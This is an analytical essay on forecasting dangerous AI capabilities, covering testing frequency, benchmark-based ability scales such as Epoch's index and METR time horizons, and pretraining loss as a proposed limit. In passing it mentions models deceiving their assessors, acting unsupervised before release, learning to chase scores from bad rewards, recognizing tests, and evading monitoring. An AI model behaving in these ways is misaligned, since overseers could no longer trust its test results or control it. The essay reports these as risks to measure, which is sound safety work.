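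A developer can make such jumps less likely by taking smaller steps. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies that raise capabilities in small, planned steps usually meet fewer surprises, and that large jumps call for earlier and more thorough testing. Bova and colleagues suggest that a government could require incremental scaling when risks approach a threshold and past tests have tended to underestimate them. They worry that competition will push companies to take larger steps, leaving testers only a few widely spaced models to learn from.

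How much the frequency of testing matters depends on how smoothly abilities grow. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin it had promised. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The abrupt change in results on AISI's hardest cyber exercise suggests that such predictions are now necessary for some tasks, although an all-or-nothing score can exaggerate a jump.

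### Checkpoints during training

Training a large model can take months, and developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. They can test these checkpoints to break one large step between tests into many small ones.

Suppose the model that makes three quarters' progress trains for three months, and its log odds rise evenly from −3.6 to 0. Its success rate is 8.3% after one month and 23% after two. With weekly tests, an alarm set at 5% would go off after three weeks, a little over two months before training ends. That is much better than no notice, but almost four months less than the safeguards need. The main benefit of weekly testing is that the developer can stop training while the model is still below the threshold, before there is a dangerous file for anyone to steal.

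The attempts are affordable. AISI paid $85 for one long attempt at a simulated network attack, and at that price, 50 attempts on each of 13 weekly checkpoints would cost about $55,000. Getting a meaningful result from an unfinished model is harder. An early checkpoint typically lacks the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, so it may fail a task that the finished model would complete. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may be uninformative before fine-tuning, and that testing during training still has technical problems that need research. Developers could fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it, but that would take computing power and staff time every week.

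Thorough tests also take too long to run often. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days, while bottleneck assessments of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. If training continued during a two-week assessment, the example model's odds of success would rise by about 70%, and the result would apply only to an earlier version of the model. Developers cannot run laboratory trials with novices every week. They can realistically check only the training loss (a running measure of prediction error) and quick automated tests like those that some companies already use as leading indicators.

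### What changes between tests

A model can also become more dangerous after its release without changing, because users find better ways to use it. One of the simplest is best-of-N, in which the user has the model try several times and keeps the best result. The fourth model in the running example succeeds in 23% of attempts, but has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The third model, at 8.3%, reaches 50% with eight tries. Best-of-N works only for an attacker who can recognize a success and loses little by failing, but for such an attacker it can help as much as three or even six months of progress.

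Testers can overlook such methods. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering. It believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

Gains after release are the best reason to test an old model again. If somebody publishes a better tool for the fourth model, a developer that retests every τ months would find the change within that time, while one that tests only new models would miss it. The developer can then restrict access if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum adds that being able to modify a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, since a sudden disaster may leave no time to intervene.

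Tests timed for release can also come after the danger has begun, because companies use their models internally first. A model can be stolen or act without supervision before release, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that it may deceive the people assessing it. If a company uses a model for two months before testing it, even a perfect test can detect these dangers two months late.

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. That is enough time to run automated tests and perhaps a bottleneck assessment, but not to build major safeguards if the result is bad. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.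 They could notice a change in a model without waiting for the next scheduled test.

### Intervals in practice

A company might choose to test less often to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, as Anthropic did. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of its quarterly tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months.

In the running example, that change would reduce guaranteed notice by three months. The extra time would make up for this if it let testers raise the odds of success they get from a model by a factor of 3.3. Such a gain is plausible when the tests lack something basic. For example, giving the third model three tries instead of one raises its success rate from 8.3% to 23%, which increases its odds of success by almost exactly that factor. Once testers have made the easy improvements, a longer interval is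 harder to justify. In any case, a developer can run quick tests every month and do thorough elicitation twice a year.

The policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026 sets deadlines for publishing its risk analyses. The company issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. That determination may come some time after staff start using the model. Anthropic asks outside experts who review a Risk Report to comment within 30 days of receiving it. The company may test far more often than it publishes, but outsiders could still learn about a dangerous internal model a month after the company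 does.

Some developers avoid relying on the testing schedule. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that put safeguards in place before they know the results, make them strong enough for the whole range of likely results, and finish the detailed tests during a limited release. This removes the need for an early alarm, but the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary.

Outside evaluators have also often had little time for each round of tests. Bova and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading companies typically gave them limited time with new systems. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 model that year, it had far fewer resources than its own protocol recommended. METR expected its results to underestimate the model's abilities, partly because it had little time to improve the software through which the model used tools. In the running example, testers who measure only half the true odds lose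 1.7 months of notice, nearly as much as a developer gains by testing monthly instead of quarterly.

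## Capability scales built from many tests

To use a ladder of precursor tests as a scale, testers need to know how much harder each test is than the one before. School examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit papers of different difficulty. They often use item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate both the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of right and wrong answers. The result is a latent scale, which measures an ability that people infer from results on many tasks rather than observe directly.

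### From verdicts to a number

The usual formula for the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the success rate rises as ability passes difficulty.

The log odds of success are then a(θ − b). If the dangerous task in the running example has difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1, each model's ability θ equals its log odds of success on that task. The five models therefore have abilities of −4.8, −3.6, −2.4, −1.2 and 0.

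Suppose testers add two easier tasks with the same discrimination, and give the third model 20 attempts at each of the three.

| Task | Difficulty | True success rate | Typical successes in 20 | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 | 83% | 17 | 0.14 |
| Medium | −2 | 40% | 8 | 0.24 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 8.3% | 2 | 0.08 |

Testers estimate the model's ability by finding the value that best accounts for these counts. With equal discriminations, the estimate depends only on the total of 27 successes. The formula predicts about 21 successes at an ability of −3, 30 at −2, and 27 at −2.33, which is close to the true ability of −2.4.

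The last column is a²P(1 − P), which statisticians call information. It peaks when the model succeeds half the time, because a result that testers could have predicted hardly changes their estimate. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information from all attempts. For these 60 attempts it is 0.33, or less than a month of progress. Sixty attempts at the dangerous task alone would give 0.47.

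Easier tasks help far more with early models. For the first model, one attempt at the easy task provides about as much information as 26 attempts at the dangerous one. Six months before the crossing, a developer who had made 100 attempts at each task with each of the first three models could estimate with 95% confidence that the crossing was 4.5 to 8.1 months away. Getting a range that narrow from the dangerous task alone took about 2,000 attempts per model.

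This calculation assumes that the testers already know how hard the dangerous task is, which they can't learn from the easier ones. If the third model fails all 20 attempts at the dangerous task, they can conclude only that the task's difficulty is at least 1.8 above the model's ability. At the current pace, the crossing would be at least 4.6 months away, with no upper limit. Two successes would instead put the crossing between 2 and 11 months away.

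### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known general scale of this kind comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treated each benchmark as a single item and its percentage score as the success rate. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and discriminations together, choosing the values that best predicted the real scores. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

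The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so a score has no meaning by itself. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the discriminations. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an early benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The current index, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

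Benchmarks vary a lot in discrimination. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level sharply but is little help in comparing others. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

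Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest, hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The dangerous task has the same problem. If a developer put it on the scale in the same way, an overestimate would make the danger look further off than it is.

To read a date off the scale, a developer fits a line to the best models' scores over time and marks the level at which the danger begins. If C is the best current score, L the marked level and r the yearly rise,

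time remaining = (L − C) / r.

Ho and colleagues estimated r at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Suppose the danger begins one unit above the best model. The time remaining is then 1.8 years, or between 1.5 and 2.2 years if the pace is the only thing in doubt. But the level is in doubt too. For small errors, the standard error of the date is roughly

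√(σ_L² + (Δt · σ_r)²) / r,

where σ_L and σ_r are the standard errors of the level and the pace, and Δt is the time remaining. With a perfectly known level it is about two months. With a standard error of 0.2 in the level, about the spread of the ten best models at the time, it is five months. A developer who needs six months to build safeguards would have to start very early to be safe against an error of that size.

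### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by the time a task takes a skilled person. Its formula, in a note by METR (2026), is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the human completion time, h is the model's time horizon and β sets the slope. This is the item response formula with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time at tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself needs.

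METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then runs each model several times on every task, fits the curve and finds the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. Because human completion times set the task difficulties, METR can fit each model separately and report results in time, a unit everybody understands.

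The scale is less reliable for long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had human timings for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest estimates are probably too high. No task in the suite took longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

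The choice of curve also matters at the top of the scale. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them it was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. A strictly better record therefore produced a worse score, which makes it awkward to attach a legal duty to such scores.

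The date is estimated as before, except that the line is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. In the January revision, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days. Suppose a developer sets the danger threshold at tasks that take a person a month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from 320 minutes would take about five doublings, or 21 months at that rate. The table shows how each source of error alone changes this estimate.

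| What varies | Months until a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 21 |
| Doubling time, 95% interval (107 to 161 days) | 17 to 26 |
| Horizon of Opus 4.5, 95% interval (170 to 729 minutes) | 16 to 25 |
| Doubling time since 2024 (89 days) | 14 |

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, a constant factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but it still shifts the date at which the line crosses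 a threshold, by about five months in this example.

METR has since extended the scale again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

### The objection that the units are invented

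Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these scales can show how fast AI is improving. That requires an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same increase in ability, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank AI models, but thinks the sizes of the gaps between them come from the modellers' choices.

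In item response theory, the size of the gaps in ability depends on the link function, the curve that converts ability into a chance of success. With the logistic curve, the step from 50% to 88% on a benchmark is twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which reduces that ratio to about 1.65. Lewis notes that the two versions fitted the data about equally well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 and 0.868. Lewis acknowledges that such choices mostly affect details and don't change the broad shape of the graph.

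A stronger assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. Lewis doubts that, on every benchmark, going from 22% to 37% reflects the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, because a scale with one part stretched and another squeezed would fit just as well.

Benchmarks also change as models do, because their makers want tests that separate current models. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models over increasingly narrow ranges of ability, the index could keep rising in a straight line. Lewis suspects that something similar happened in mid-2024, when progress on the index seemed to speed up. Reasoning models appeared around then, but so did many reasoning benchmarks, and the newer benchmarks discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as the older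 ones. METR's scale also shows an acceleration, near the point where it switches from a collection of short tasks to one of longer tasks. If changes in the tests caused both accelerations, the two scales would agree because they share a flaw. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks may really be sharper, in which case the method has handled them correctly.

The same results can also look like steady or explosive progress, depending on the scale. Lewis shows that each extra 6 percentage points of tasks completed in METR's suite corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so the straight-line rise in the share completed appears as exponential growth in the horizon. In the data Lewis used, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. If hours are the true unit of progress, that single version update was a bigger advance than everything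 from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from people, whose completion times grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But it adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When the index was launched, for example, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

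There is now direct evidence that equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relationship is nearly linear, and their method can correct for the flat part. They see no reason to expect the same relationship to hold for tasks longer than those in METR's suite.

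### What a forecast needs

A developer who only wants to predict when models will reach a dangerous level of capability can argue that the scale doesn't need equal units. Stretching the scale while preserving the order of scores changes the numbers for both the danger level and the models, but the models still reach that level on the same day. The forecast depends on the developer correctly describing how scores will change over time, and on the danger level staying at the same score.

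I find the reply largely right for short forecasts, and the running example gives a way to test it.

Suppose the developer knows the first three models' exact success rates on the dangerous task, but converts them into abilities with the cumulative normal curve, another common link function. Extending a straight line through those abilities then predicts the crossing in 8.2 months instead of the true 6. The forecast is wrong because the two curves nearly agree in the middle but differ at the ends, and all three success rates are below 10%.

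Suppose the developer also has easier tasks of graded difficulty, so that each model succeeds about half the time at one of them. The developer can then measure the pace of progress in the middle of the curve and needs the end only to place the dangerous task on the scale. The normal curve now gives 5.7 months. If the tasks are spaced closely enough, the choice of link function makes a difference of about a week instead of two months.

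Lewis anticipates the reply and accepts that extrapolating to a marked level is "fine in itself", but objects that everything then depends on the reason for thinking the danger begins at that level, which people can put off giving because the level is still in the future.

The reply also works only if the tests stay the same. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and shortened the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. If a developer had placed the danger at a four-hour horizon, GPT-5 would have been 132 days of trend growth short of it on the old version and 22 days short on the new one, although neither the model nor the danger had changed. After any such revision, the developer has to work out the danger level again from the original evidence, which is possible only if someone kept it.

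Long extrapolations are riskier still, because beyond the hardest existing task there are no dates to show how long each step takes.

The reply fails completely when the threshold is defined by the rate of progress. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, is a doubling of that rate. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that automation must be a plausible cause of the doubling. Whether the pace has doubled depends on the units. If horizons double every 131 days, progress measured in hours per day also doubles every 131 days, while progress measured in doublings per year stays constant. The threshold would therefore be triggered about three times a year on the first measure and never on the second.

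Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this estimate partly on progress on the Epoch index. Outsiders can't easily check how much the estimate depends on the choice of scale, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

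### From a general score to a particular danger

Even with a perfect general scale, researchers would have to find out how the danger depends on the score before they could tell when a model can break into a hardened network.

Ho and colleagues did a harmless version of this exercise by using their index to predict METR's horizons. The index fit the horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. Its trend implied a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This prediction was possible because many models had both an index score and a measured horizon. Few models have been tested directly for a dangerous capability, and most of those failed the test.

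Models with the same general score can also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. In METR's November update, models continued to improve quickly on tasks a computer can check, but its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports. A dangerous capability that requires good judgment could therefore arrive later than the general trend suggests, and one made up of checkable steps could arrive sooner.

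A scale for one domain does not fully solve this. Epoch AI has built one for cybersecurity by adding 34 cyber benchmarks to its usual data, but *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The cyber index can therefore reveal a sudden jump by one model, but not whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability, which a developer would need to know to set a date. The choice of tests is also a problem. When Epoch AI examined Claude Mythos Preview, it combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measured how well models exploit a known weakness, although an attacker also has to find the weakness.

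An average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. So a model with a two-hour horizon may be completely reliable at a particular dangerous two-hour task, or useless at it.

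To calibrate a scale, a developer would have to give the direct test to several models with different scores and fit a curve for the danger itself, with its own difficulty and discrimination. In the running example, estimating that difficulty with a standard error of one month takes about 82 attempts with the third model. That many attempts are easy to run for a simulated network attack, but a laboratory trial would need about as many novices as had access to models in the eight-week virology study.

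The discrimination is harder to estimate. A model that now succeeds 8.3% of the time is six months from the threshold if the discrimination is 1, three months if it is 2, and a year if it is 0.5. Another 82 attempts with the second model would leave a standard error of about 0.66, too large to tell 1 from 2. A developer could use the value from similar tasks that models have already mastered, but the dangerous task may have a different discrimination.

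Events outside the laboratory could provide a further check on the scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the release of Claude Mythos. Researchers could compare such counts with the cyber scores of the models available at the time, which would at least tie the scale to something defenders care about. But the counts also depend on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities and how quickly they report them. Counts of harm that has already begun can help researchers decide where to set the next danger level, but they come too late to warn about the current one.

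## Pretraining loss as an early measure

All of these scales need a finished model that can attempt tasks. Before that point, developers have one graded measure, the pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average prediction error on text that developers kept out of the training data.

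Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Here each word counts as one token. The developer gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Doing this for every token and averaging the results gives

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ,

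where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one.

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5%, "like" 30% and "chocolate" 2%. The three terms are 3.00, 1.20 and 3.91, and their average is 2.70. If a later model gives "chocolate" 4% and is otherwise the same, the average falls to 2.47. Neither model is likely to guess "chocolate" as its first choice, so a pass-fail test of that guess would probably give the same result for both, even though the later model's loss is lower.

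Loss therefore changes while scores on hard tasks are still zero, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmark scores do when models get nearly everything right. It is also available before reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for good results. If that stage takes two months, the developer in the running example would know the third model's loss eight months before the crossing instead of six. That would leave two months before work on safeguards has to start, if the developer could tell from the loss how dangerous the finished model would be.

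### A proposed limit

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure on the grounds that AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of text, and that other methods mostly harness what this produces. If so, progress in prediction should be the best single guide to future abilities, including those nobody has thought to test for.

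Pachocki published OpenAI's own record to support the case. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, roughly the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

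Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

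Such a limit applies a pass-fail rule to a graded measure, as ARC Evals wanted to do with its task-length score. Anyone who sees the values can tell how far models are from the limit and how fast they are approaching it.

Unlike an alarm, though, the limit would postpone the crossing until the preparations are finished. Those preparations include inventing a new way to monitor AI systems, and nobody can say how long that will take. No margin is certain to cover an unknown response time, so a commitment to stop makes more sense here than an early alarm. That commitment still requires a way to recognize that the milestone has been met. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone has one.

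### When the trend changed

Extrapolating from past pretraining loss can mislead because the rate of improvement can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports METR's analysis of the 13 models for which OpenAI had given values. METR fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

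A forecast from the older trend line would have greatly underestimated the pace of improvement. Extrapolating back from GPT-6.2 Astra at the new pace gives a loss of about 0.88 in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from there to 0.76 in about nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

The same calculation for Pachocki's window gives the following times.

| Starting point and target | At the old pace | At the new pace |
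|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) to 0.70 | 33 months | 4.7 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) to 0.68 | 44 months | 6.2 months |
| Internal model (0.732) to 0.70 | 17 months | 2.5 months |
| Internal model (0.732) to 0.68 | 28 months | 4.0 months |

If a danger began at 0.70 and safeguards took six months, a developer who trusted the older trend would expect to have plenty of time, even counting from the internal model. At the new pace, that developer would already be more than three months late. A margin in loss that gave six months' notice at the old pace now gives less than four weeks.

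METR estimates the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times. If the old pace is right, GPT-6.2 Astra's successors would take 3 to 8 months to reach 0.70. The fit leaves out the internal model, and the test data is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. It adds that the values may not correct for a change in how models after GPT-4 split text into tokens. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, but expresses doubt about this.

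Part of Ord's concern is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three losses correlated strongly. This is decent evidence that testing on code rather than other text matters little, although OpenAI's training data may differ from that of the open models.

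The acceleration is also partly an argument for using loss as an early measure. At the new pace, models improve as much in under two months as they did in a year on the old trend, so people at OpenAI could have noticed the change within a model or two. A run of "not found" verdicts would not have shown it. Outsiders had to wait for the November post, about nine months after the acceleration began.

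### Progress that loss leaves out

METR also found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale built from many benchmarks, had not sped up nearly as much as improvements in the loss. The opposite has happened before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index scores began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Yet OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed the first acceleration and overestimated the second, as measured by the index.

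Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this objection first in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reproduces the figures behind the argument in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index.

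| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. A given drop in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed rise in the index. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss fell by 0.002, and by another 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while the loss fell by 0.141. Anthropic's models show a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

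Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models by predicting each model's index score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Progress from sources other than lower loss was therefore 52% as fast as total progress (95% interval 35% to 75%).

If that figure applied to the running example, a cap on loss imposed six months before the crossing would delay the crossing until 8 to 17 months after the cap, with a central estimate of 11.5. That would help a developer who needs six months. But Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies, particularly if a cap left them with no other way to improve. They would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning than the open-weight developers did.

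Kaplan expects that companies would take smaller base models and train them harder with reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be dangerous, because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through the same later training, stronger base models had lower, and therefore better, scores for misaligned behavior, ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was in a test. The shift toward reinforcement learning would also make pretraining loss a worse guide to capability, because more of the progress would come from a stage that loss doesn't measure.

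### Gaming, comparison and stored progress

A company can easily make a model's pretraining loss worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would assign Z zero probability, so its log-perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this trick, but Kaplan lists subtler ones, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so the company loses almost nothing by making it look bad. To get a lower index score, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

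This is a serious objection to using loss as a limit but a weak one to using it as a private warning, because a developer gains nothing by deceiving itself about its own model. Outsiders would rely on published values, so they would need auditors to read the training code and perhaps train the model further to recover hidden ability. Even honest companies might disagree about what counts as gaming. For example, Larsen and colleagues ask how the rule should treat a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once.

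Losses reported by different companies can't be compared directly either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If one model reads a word as one token with a loss of 0.9, and another reads it as two tokens with the same total loss, the second averages 0.45 per token without predicting any better. The companies also use different test data, so we can't conclude that Fable 5.2, with a loss of 0.237, is far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, with 0.761. This problem looks solvable, since Ivanov corrected for the difference in tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

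Under a cap, researchers would also keep finding better training methods that their company couldn't use in a stronger model. When the company lifted or broke the cap, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could quickly catch up to what the methods allowed. A developer who plans by lead time would face the same problem as with the skipped releases in the running example, because a forecast based on the capped years would give a date that is much too late.

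Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI progress. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods and, eventually, advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but combine it with index scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Embedded evaluators would test internal models, and a company would wait some days before using a new one for capabilities research. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the index, so evaluators with access only to released models would have been well behind the frontier.

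### From loss to a particular danger

Pachocki also acknowledged that loss is detached from evaluations that developers can act on, and that its floor, the lowest value it can reach, is unknown. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Equal falls in loss may mean very different things depending on where the floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data would cover more than a third of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.60, but only a sixth if it were 0.40.

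Larsen and colleagues don't worry much about either problem, because they think companies should slow down now whatever models can do at the next loss level. That is a coherent reason to support a cap, but it doesn't make loss a warning of any specific capability. A security team preparing for automated attacks needs to know roughly when a model will be able to carry them out. The blog post on OpenAI's data quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values. Researchers identified the known levels, including the one for mathematics, after the capabilities had appeared.

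A developer could try to establish the missing relationship between loss and dangerous capability for one danger. In the running example, suppose the loss falls by 0.02 with each new model while the log odds of success at the dangerous task rise by 1.2. After three models, the developer could use the fourth model's loss to predict a success rate of 23% before reinforcement learning began. Now suppose that half of each rise had come from reinforcement learning, and the developer doubles that contribution for the fourth model. The actual success rate would be 35%, and the forecast would be a month and a half behind. The developer also needs earlier models that sometimes succeed, because if they all failed, it could not use their losses to predict where the danger begins.

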